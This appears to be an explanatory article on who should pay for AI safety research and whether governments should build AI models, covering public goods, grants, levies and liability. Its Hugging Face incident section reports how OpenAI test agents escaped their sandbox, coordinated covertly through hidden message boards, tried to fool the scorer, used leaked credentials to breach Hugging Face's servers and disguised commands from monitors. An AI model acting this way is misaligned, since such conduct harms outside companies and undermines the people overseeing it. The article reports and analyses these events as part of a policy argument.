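# Public funding for AI safety research and government-built AI models

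## What governments are being asked to fund and build

As artificial intelligence (AI) grows more capable, governments are being asked to pay for much more research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. A second proposal is that public bodies should train their own AI models, or pay most of the cost of training them, and run them for purposes such as health care, education and public administration rather than for profit. Advocates often make both proposals together, and both stem from unease about how much a few companies now decide.

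People can support public funding for AI safety research without supporting government-built models, and vice versa. Caleb Watney, co-founder of a US think tank on innovation policy, asked Congress in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023) to fund research on cyber defence, privacy, better tests and ways to explain how models work, along with computing power for academics. He did not ask for government-built models. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier do want governments to build models. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they call the concentration of power and wealth among the owners of AI companies the most urgent danger, and research on accidents would not remove it. Someone who fears that AI systems will slip out of human control, and who distrusts governments as software developers, can back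 the research and oppose the models. Someone who finds that fear overblown but dislikes relying on three or four firms for public services can back the models and oppose the research.

The two proposals can overlap. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public models, expects public developers to work out safe practices that companies could then copy. Some public money for AI funds neither proposal. The US government's Genesis Mission, described in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), funds the use of AI to speed up science, which doesn't necessarily make AI safer or produce a publicly owned model.

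### The companies and their money

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) build most of them. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir begin their case for public alternatives with this fact in *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer.

Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, or compute, and spending on it gives a sense of scale for public budgets in this field. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to a *Financial Times* count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. That count dates from the spring, but Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gave a similar total of $720–740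 billion after the companies' October results, with about $220 billion from Amazon alone.

The $725 billion is capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips and leaves out most of what a company pays its researchers. Most of the money is for AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). The four firms do not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their compute from larger companies. The figure gives a sense of how much the industry is investing in AI, but it does not measure spending on research, let alone on safety.

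### What the research consists of

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour. One example is machine unlearning, which is aimed at misuse. Models trained on a large part of the internet pick up hazardous knowledge, and researchers try to remove it after training without affecting the rest of what the model knows. Current methods tend to make the model worse at other tasks, according to *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

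Alignment is the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first until the second scores its answers highly. This made chatbots far more useful, which is one reason companies pay for such work without government prompting. A known weakness is that the model learns to give answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery or confident mistakes. Much alignment research involves finding and fixing cases where the answers people approve of differ from what developers and users intend.

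Singh (2026) observes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can expose failures but cannot prove that none remain. This limitation has led to interest in interpretability, research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Developers do not write a language model's rules line by line. Training sets a vast number of numerical values, and even the developers cannot simply read off what those values do. The Federation of American Scientists' memo borrows a comparison between interpretability and an MRI scan, which shows a doctor what is going on inside a patient.

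One paper that Watney cited to Congress, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, is an example of this work. Individual units inside a small language model were hard to interpret because a single unit might respond to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text. The researchers trained a second network to split the combined activity of many units into separate patterns, many of which had one recognisable subject, such as DNA sequences or legal language. If researchers could do this reliably for a frontier model, an inspector might look for the pattern associated with deception instead of waiting for a lie to appear in the model's answers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies thought in 2025 that a reliable understanding of model internals could take five to ten years.

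### Public goods and externalities

Arguments over who should pay for AI safety research and government-built models often use the economic term "public good". A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting is the usual example. One person's use of a street lamp leaves no less light for anyone else, and the council cannot switch it off only for people who have not paid their taxes.

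An externality is a cost or benefit to people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. For example, a car's exhaust fumes harm people on the pavement, and a flu vaccination helps protect the vaccinated person's colleagues, who paid nothing for it.

A published safety finding is a public good, like a street lamp. Suppose a university group discovers how to train a model to resist a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, and publishes the method. Every AI company can then use it without leaving less for the others, and the university cannot charge them for it. The finding also has an externality, because even people who never use a chatbot are a little safer when criminals find one harder to exploit. These two features are the basis of the market failure argument, which holds that companies left to themselves will do too little of this work.

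A company can keep competitors from using a finding by not publishing it. Even a method that is free to read may be expensive to apply, because building it into a model takes engineers and compute.

By contrast, when a company serves a model through a paid interface, the customer's software sends a question to the company's computers. The company charges for the answer and can cut off anyone who does not pay. Each answer also uses processor time that other customers cannot use at that moment. This capacity is in short supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

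Public ownership alone would not make a chatbot a public good in the economists' sense, because it would still run on a limited number of chips and the state could require a fee or a citizen's login. The Public AI Network lists "permanent public goods" as one of three defining features of public AI, along with public access and public accountability, but it uses the term more loosely, to mean lasting funding and protection against private owners restricting access. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, come closer to the economists' sense. Once online, the file is a public good, though the hardware needed to run it is not. The case for publicly funded safety research can therefore rest fairly directly on the theory of public goods, while the case for a government-built model needs either open weights or another argument, such as fair access or democratic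 control.

### Where the proposals came from

The call for safety funding grew out of a long practice of paying for basic research with taxes. Watney told the committee that the government should fund AI research even though private firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because the amount of money in a field doesn't determine the kind of research it buys. He cited decades of federal support for solar and wind power, military funding of the early internet, and the Human Genome Project, and he thought interpretability deserved an effort on the scale of the genome project. Similar recommendations predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the US government's 2019 AI research plan and the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI both recommended more federal money for making AI systems interpretable.

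The idea of government-built models has a different origin, the "public option" in the American debate on health care. This is an insurance plan that the government runs in competition with private insurers, so that people can choose it and private plans have to match it. Schneier and his co-authors applied the idea to language models in an article for *Slate*, which the AI company Imbue summarised. The Public AI Network credits Schneier and Sanders with coining the phrase "public AI" in another essay, *Build AI by the People, for the People*. By the end of 2023, Schneier had compared a public model to roads and the post in *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023), and a group within Britain's Labour Party had proposed a "BritGPT". The idea has since moved closer to the political mainstream. In June 2026 the commentator Ezra Klein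 called for a government-developed public option, which the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposed.

Other advocates cite electricity as a precedent. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and that the public Tennessee Valley Authority followed. Watney cites the internet's military funding to argue for research grants, while Schneier and colleagues cite ARPANET, the network it grew from, to argue for public AI. Both have a point, since the US government paid for both the research and a working network.

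### What a government can do

The instruments below run roughly from those that leave most to others to those that put the state in charge.

- A grant is money in advance for work that researchers propose. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a £5 million fund in 2025 with up to £200,000 for each project, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. The four big technology firms get through that much in about five minutes. The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), promised priority to work that would not happen without the grant, which is a guard against crowding out, the effect by which public money replaces private spending instead of adding to it.
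- With a prize, the government names a problem and pays whoever solves it, so the entrants bear the cost of failure. The British package in UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats* includes £15 million for AI solutions to problems of public policy, mainly in health care. An advance market commitment is a close relative: the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. Tax credits reward the research through a lower tax bill.
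- A government can set up its own institute, hire researchers as staff and choose what they study. The UK's AI Security Institute does this alongside its grants.
- Free compute means that the state buys or borrows computing power and shares out time on it. The US National AI Research Resource is a scheme of this kind, and Watney backed it because academics otherwise lack machines that large companies take for granted. Such a scheme can support safety research and public model-building alike.
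- To train a model, a public body gathers the data, the compute and the staff and does the work itself. Swiss public researchers built the language model Apertus this way, on supercomputers the country already had. Sanders and Schneier admire its openness and concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance.
- Buying a model, or access to one, leaves the building to a company, and the government sets its terms in the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' memo would have US agencies favour systems whose workings are easier to explain.
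- Taking over a company, wholly or in part, means acquiring its shares by purchase or by law. Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders who writes with Schneier) wants a public fund to take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with votes and board seats to match. President Trump has also warmed to a government stake, to the alarm of the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg (2026), in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*. A golden share is milder, and would give the government a veto when public safety is at risk.

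In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani treat who pays for an AI system, who controls it and who decides what it is for as three separate political choices. A government can easily make the first and neglect the others. Sanders and Schneier see that risk in "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should invest in AI infrastructure at home. They write that technology companies like to sell it to governments, and that the public can end up financing data centres without any guarantee of a say in how they are run.

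## The case for public funding of safety and interpretability research

The usual argument for publicly funding AI safety research is that companies will do too little of it, even when its benefits exceed its cost. Advocates give several reasons. A company earns back only part of the value of a safety finding, because rivals and the public benefit too. Many of the people hurt when an AI system fails have no connection with the company that built it. Staff and compute used for safety can't go into the next product, so the company could fall behind its competitors. Some of the research could take a decade or produce nothing useful. Advocates also say that governments can fund this work on a scale that donors cannot.

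### Why a company turns down a worthwhile project

Suppose a project to keep AI agents within their permissions costs $100 million. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools, and all the figures here are invented.) Success would be worth $60 million to the company that pays, through fewer failures and more confident customers. It would also be worth $50 million to each of four rivals and $1 billion to the public in harm avoided. The total is $1.26 billion, more than 12 times the cost. But the company would get only $60 million of that, a loss of $40 million, so it declines. Each rival would lose $50 million by paying alone, so they decline too.

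Together the five companies stand to gain $260 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $20 million for research worth at least $50 million to it, and the project goes ahead. But a company that refuses to pay still gets the result once the others publish it. If one drops out, the other four still gain more than the $25 million each would have to pay, so each company has a reason to hope the others will pay without it.

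Liability could lead a company to fund the project on its own. Suppose the law makes each company pay for the harm its own models cause, and the $1 billion of harm divides evenly among the five. The project would then save the first company $200 million in damages on top of its $60 million, so it would pay the full $100 million without help. Partial liability could also be enough, since the company needs only another $40 million to break even. It would go ahead if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm its models cause.

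Both remedies are less effective when the research may fail. If the chance of success is one in five, every expected gain falls to a fifth of what it would be if success were certain, while the cost stays the same. The table shows the first company's position, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Cost to the company | Gain if success is certain | Expected gain at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
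| Pays alone | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Shares the cost with four rivals | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| Pays alone and is liable for harm | 100 | 260 | 52 |
| Shares the cost and is liable for harm | 20 | 260 | 52 |

Neither cost sharing nor liability alone would persuade the company to take the long shot. The project is still worthwhile for society, with an expected gain of $252 million, and public money has its clearest role here. A grant of a little over $88 million would persuade the company, and a little over $40 million would be enough if success were certain.

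Public funding would not be justified if the chance of success fell below about 8%, because the project would not be worth $100 million even to society as a whole. If success were certain and the company's own gain were $110 million instead of $60 million, the company would do the work anyway, and a grant would only replace its money.

### How well the premises hold up

The case depends mainly on the claims about shared benefits and harm to outsiders, because without them companies would have about as much reason to fund the research as society does. Watney told Congress in 2023 that models had become more capable much faster than they had become robust, secure or interpretable, and he blamed a market failure. Companies spend less time studying how models reach decisions in general than finding commercial uses for them. They also publicise, or invent, tests that make their own models look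 good, which leaves buyers without a common way to compare models. A trusted common test is useful to everyone, but no single company has much reason to build one.

Still, companies do some of this research and give it away. The Federation of American Scientists credits the makers of the most advanced systems with recent milestones in interpretability, so the argument from shared benefits doesn't apply to all safety research. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a separate memo from the same organisation, Kraprayoon (2025) sensibly argues that companies will fix failures that lose them customers or bring lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. They are less likely to pay for fundamental research into why models develop unexpected abilities, which is expensive and brings little immediate return.

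Harm to outsiders is also a problem, and Kraprayoon points out that it is especially hard to deal with when many agents interact, because it may be unclear which developer or user is responsible. But harm to outsiders is as good an argument for making companies pay damages as for giving researchers grants. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, argued that the industry might slow down only if the law held companies clearly liable for the harm they cause.

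Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes the strongest version of the claim about competition. In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, published in August 2026, ARI argues that market pressure, rivalry between executives and geopolitical tension steer companies towards more capable models and away from research on reliability. This is plausible, but ARI doesn't measure how much research is lost. University grants wouldn't slow the race, but they would fund research without any company having to give up product development. If the resulting method made a model slower or more expensive to run, competition could still keep companies from using it.

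The time research takes matters most for interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists compared the companies' estimate of five to ten years with a forecast that AI could match human abilities as early as 2027, and argued that the government should try to close the gap. Long horizons add to the case for public money mainly where the benefits are hard for companies to capture. An uncertain payoff alone does not deter the big technology firms, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres without knowing what they will earn. But they can charge for the use of a data centre, which they can't do for a published explanation of how models work. Public funders face the same risk that the research will fail. The Federation's memo acknowledges that interpretability has sceptics, and says that a safety strategy also needs testing and control measures.

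The claim about donors is the weakest of the five. In 2023 Watney cited a $1 million OpenAI grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, which he thought far too small to influence the field. Wojciech Zaremba has since reported, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship programme would cost about $40 million a year, so a single donor can already outspend some proposals put to government. Not all of the Foundation's money is for the safety of AI models, since the programme also covers engineered pandemics, cyberdefence and the effects of AI on young people.

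A foundation tied to OpenAI is also an awkward funder for people whose job is to find faults in OpenAI's models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, has a better argument for government involvement than scale. Its *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) says that federal programmes for testing advanced AI can offer neutrality, continuity and access to classified information. Donors might match the continuity, but they can't give researchers access to classified information.

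### What the advocates would buy

Most of these advocates, though not Kraprayoon, name interpretability as a priority. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists describes some practical uses for it. Developers can already try to correct an outdated fact in a trained model, but the correction may damage the model's performance elsewhere. A better understanding of how models store knowledge could reduce that damage. Developers also find jailbreaks only by trial and error, and interpretability might help block them. The memo recommends that federal agencies and companies attack the models used for national security, then fund interpretability research on the weaknesses they find.

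ARI groups interpretability with alignment and adversarial robustness (a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to trick it) under what it calls assurance science. It says researchers have not yet produced reliable defences. It wants Congress to fund steady research programmes and a few very ambitious projects, with the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step.

CNAS proposes public funding for research on the reliability of AI for national security, common standards and tests, and shared compute for academics. It favors projects that inform policy, help the government carry it out, or support foundational research, as well as work that companies have little commercial reason to do or publish. It also wants research that assumes AI will keep improving quickly, and argues that such work is most useful in the future where AI matters most. Its list includes drug discovery and biomanufacturing,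 which are not safety research. CNAS describes some of those uses as commercially valuable, so the market-failure argument for funding them is weaker.

Watney's list leans more towards security. Anthropic's chief executive had recently conceded that a determined state could steal the company's model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Watney wanted research on confidential computing, which could keep weights encrypted even during training and use, so that a thief would have to attack the hardware. The methods were immature and made computers much slower. He also asked for ways to train models on sensitive data, such as medical records, without direct access to the data. As an example of testing, he cited the US government's public ranking of face recognition systems, which gives companies a reason to do well on a test they did not choose.

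Kraprayoon also proposes funding for the protection of hardware and model weights, for better ways of measuring what models can do, and for research on groups of agents, including ways to detect and prevent harmful collective behaviour. Kraprayoon warned in the June 2025 memo that agents might coordinate covertly and combine their abilities to get round safeguards. The research would run through a consortium led by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies would lend models and compute and keep full commercial rights to the results. Those rights would make it easier to get companies to join, but harder to argue that taxpayers should fund the research.

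The $40 million fellowship programme would support early-career researchers and make small, fast grants. The four largest technology firms spend that much on capital projects in about half an hour. Kraprayoon suggests the programme could start as a $5–10 million pilot funded from existing budgets.

Watney also gives a reason for funding this research that does not depend on market failure. Governments can only set standards that are technically possible to meet. A law requiring banks to explain an AI model's lending decisions, for example, would achieve little if nobody could explain them. Research can give governments more rules to choose from and ease some trade-offs, such as the one between privacy and accuracy.

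### The Hugging Face incident

ARI builds its case on an attack in July 2026 against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the test in isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It left off the safeguards it applies to public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

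According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training could fetch software packages from an internal store, and some discovered they could also write to it. On 12 May one agent left a note there asking others for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

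An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm during a test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

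A day later the agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

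Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked, not an attempt to steal answers.

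On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

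METR's account is independent but narrow. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7–13 July, so it did not check what OpenAI says about May and June or about its own response. The team also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it said the agents were often unreliable.

### Too little research, or poor containment?

ARI argues that there was "no line of code to fix", since nobody had programmed the models to break out, and that the answer is a better science of controlling them. But OpenAI could have fixed several problems without new science. Many separate tests used the same login for the package store, and staff let a test continue after an alarm. OpenAI already had a system that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the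 road ahead* (2026) says that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI produced both findings itself, with hindsight, so they may overstate how well its safeguards work.

Several commentators blamed poor containment. Cal Newport wrote that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness, and the security company Bitdefender said that OpenAI should be held accountable for failing to isolate its test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, went further and rejected controls that depend on predicting what a model will do. It wants something outside the model to limit what the model can do. If such external limits could always work, a company would have much less need to understand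 the model's reasoning.

The reports from OpenAI and METR make it hard to accept Newport's further view that no agent had gone "rogue", since the test systems were designed to hack into servers. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and attacked it anyway. One hesitated to do unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

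Better containment would have confined these agents without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the model behind most of the attack had probed its surroundings more and more during one training run. The training rewarded the model for completing tasks, and it sometimes earned the reward by breaking through a barrier. This matters beyond the test because companies want to sell agents that work on customers' systems with internet access, and sealing those agents off would defeat their purpose.

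It also isn't clear that OpenAI's remedies will fix the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs produce this kind of misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. Monitoring is also imperfect, since METR found that agents had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive.

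Poor containment better explains why the attack succeeded, but the agents' behaviour is a good reason for more alignment research. The case for interpretability research is weaker, because the agents wrote out their plans in words and a monitor could have caught them without knowing anything about the model's internal computation. Interpretability would have been more useful if the agents had hidden their reasoning, as future models might.

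Whether taxpayers should fund the research is a separate question. OpenAI could afford better containment before the attack, and afterwards it paused part of its training, moved staff to safety work and expanded its monitoring at its own expense. This suggests a public failure can push a company to spend more, though only after an outsider has been harmed. CNAS reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

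The investigation is a stronger argument for public funding than the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. It worked at OpenAI by invitation, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had made some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging companies from letting outsiders in. Public funding could free investigators from relying on a company for resources, but it can't guarantee access to the company's models and records, which they would still need.

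## The case that AI companies should pay

Some people who think AI companies should fund safety research themselves expect them to do so without any push from government, because unsafe products are bad business. Others argue that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it, and that governments may have to force companies to pay.

### What customers will pay for

A bank that gives an AI agent access to customers' accounts needs to know that the agent will stay within its instructions. A supplier with better evidence of this should win the contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Accidents also harm the company that causes them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, accepts that frontier developers have strong reasons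 to avoid catastrophes that would ruin their reputations and bring in regulators.

A dollar may also fund more safety research at an AI company than at a university, because the companies already have the frontier models, the compute and many of the experts, while a university has to ask for access.

AI companies sometimes delay training for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The claim about Anthropic comes from its own share prospectus, though companies that mislead investors in a prospectus risk being sued.

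But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. The bank will pay for an agent that doesn't lose its money, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger design a pathogen. Customers also can't see most of what a company spends on safety. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) reports that OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a new safety team in 2023, then disbanded the team within a year. Price competition adds to the pressure to cut spending that customers can't see. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customer demand therefore gives companies good reason to fund research on reliability, but little reason to fund research on rare disasters that would mainly hurt other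 people.

### Why the risk-maker should pay

Environmental policy has a similar rule, the "polluter pays" principle. If taxpayers clean up after a factory, the factory has no reason to pollute less, and the price of its goods leaves out the cost of the cleanup. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the legal scholars Eyal and Arbel (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI, where, in Arbel's summary, private firms reap the rewards while society bears the risks.

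The companies' valuations make a public subsidy look odd. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and Anthropic was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in its stock market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). According to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), neither company pays US federal corporate income tax, because neither is profitable, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A high valuation suggests that a company could raise more money from investors before turning to taxpayers, though it doesn't mean the company has spare cash.

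The companies might not bear the cost in the end. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that taxes on chips, power and data centres add to costs at every later stage of production, and that owners of capital pass much of the burden on to workers. A tax on AI revenue would have some of the same effect, since many buyers use AI to make something else. If Anthropic raised its prices to cover the tax, its customers would pay. That still seems fairer than charging people who never use the product, but it weakens the claim that rich companies would pay.

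The principle is also hard to apply when the party creating the risk has no revenue. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from it, and a criminal who misuses the model will not contribute to a research fund.

### A levy on revenue

With a levy, the law sets the rate and an independent fund can choose the research. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy of this kind to fund culture. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, would pay a share of revenue into a central fund. A company couldn't avoid the levy by moving its headquarters, because the levy would depend on where the company does business.

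The table shows what a 1% levy would raise from Anthropic and OpenAI, using unaudited figures for July to September 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's are less certain because PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) attributes its revenue and operating loss to unnamed sources.

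| Company | Quarterly revenue (unaudited) | Quarterly operating loss (unaudited) | 1% levy for the quarter | Levy over a year at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | $567 million | $170 million | $678 million |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
| Both | $26.96 billion | $11.5 billion | $270 million | $1.08 billion |

The four big technology firms planned to spend as much on capital projects every 13 hours as the annual total. The estimate depends on the date. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), which would raise its share to $500 million.

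A $1.08 billion grant programme could fund the same research as the levy if the same people chose the projects. The programme would cost the public about $3 per US resident, while the companies or their customers would pay for the levy. A tax on profits would have raised nothing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses. If neither company had raised its prices, the levy would have increased Anthropic's operating loss by 30% and OpenAI's by less than 1%.

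The grants might add more research than the levy. If the companies recovered a quarter of the levy by cutting their own safety work, the levy would add only about $810 million of research a year. Grants to universities would add the full $1.08 billion, unless the companies also cut back because someone else was now doing the work.

Income from a levy would also rise and fall with sales. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so a 1% levy would have raised $14 million instead of $170 million. Grants depend on annual budgets, but politicians can also redirect money from a levy. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

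Companies could reduce what they owe by changing how they record sales. The Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a partner kept $20 of a $100 sale, a 1% levy would be $1 under the first method and 80 cents under the second. A company that sells AI as part of an office software package could attribute most of the price to the other software.

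Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing and had no paying customers. Michigan Law's *Regulating Autonomous AI Through Taxation* describes a proposal by the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah to tax an AI agent's income instead, at a rate that depends on how much harm the agent does. The government or an independent nonprofit would score the harm. An agent trying to maximise its after-tax income would then have a reason to behave well, but also a reason to fool the scorer. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer in July.

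### A required share of research budgets

Governments could instead require each company to spend a fixed share of its research budget on safety. A group of prominent researchers has called for at least a third, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023). Each company would choose its own projects, and the work would stay close to the frontier models.

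Companies could also easily relabel product work as safety. Suppose the law requires a company to spend 20% of its research budget on safety, and the company spends $50 million out of $1 billion. It already spends another $150 million on getting its coding agent to follow instructions. If it calls this alignment research, it can report $200 million of safety spending and comply without funding any new projects. The label might be defensible, since reinforcement learning from human feedback is both an alignment technique and a way to make a better chatbot.

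A tax credit has the same problem with definitions. ARI's proposal would reward research on what Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* calls "AI security and responsible AI development". That phrase could cover a lot of ordinary engineering unless the law defined it tightly. A credit also leaves taxpayers paying part of the cost. Eyal and Arbel would combine credits with rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and spend the money from those penalties on public AI safety research.

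### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets the company choose the research, and it will favour whatever it expects to reduce its damages. This works less well for the largest disasters. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack that uses a model from Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. The company could not pay most of the claims, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent such an attack.

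*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) borrows its approach to liability from nuclear power. Only AI developers would be liable for catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks, monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses. The cap would make the risk easier to insure, but losses above it would fall on victims or the public.

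A company can make liability harder to prove by keeping poor records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety practices already makes it hard to establish who is responsible, and proposes that developers document their safety work. A company could also limit what it pays by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, although compulsory insurance would make this less effective.

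Insurance may not lead to much research either. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Insurers may also be unable to tell careful developers from careless ones, because they have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of crashes that car insurers can learn from. If they can't, they will charge both about the same, and a developer will save little by becoming safer.

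### Conditions on licences and contracts

A government could refuse to license or buy a model until the developer pays for particular research or gives outsiders access. Officials would then decide what research was necessary. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). A regulator with that power could make research a condition of approval.

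One possible condition, proposed in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), is that companies release small models derived from their largest ones, which outside researchers could study without access to the originals. The paper cites evidence that safety methods developed on small models also work on frontier models. The condition would be less useful for dangers that appear only in the largest models.

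A company could avoid a condition on release by using the model only in-house. It could also turn down a government contract if meeting the conditions would cost more than the contract was worth.

### The Institute for Progress's proposal

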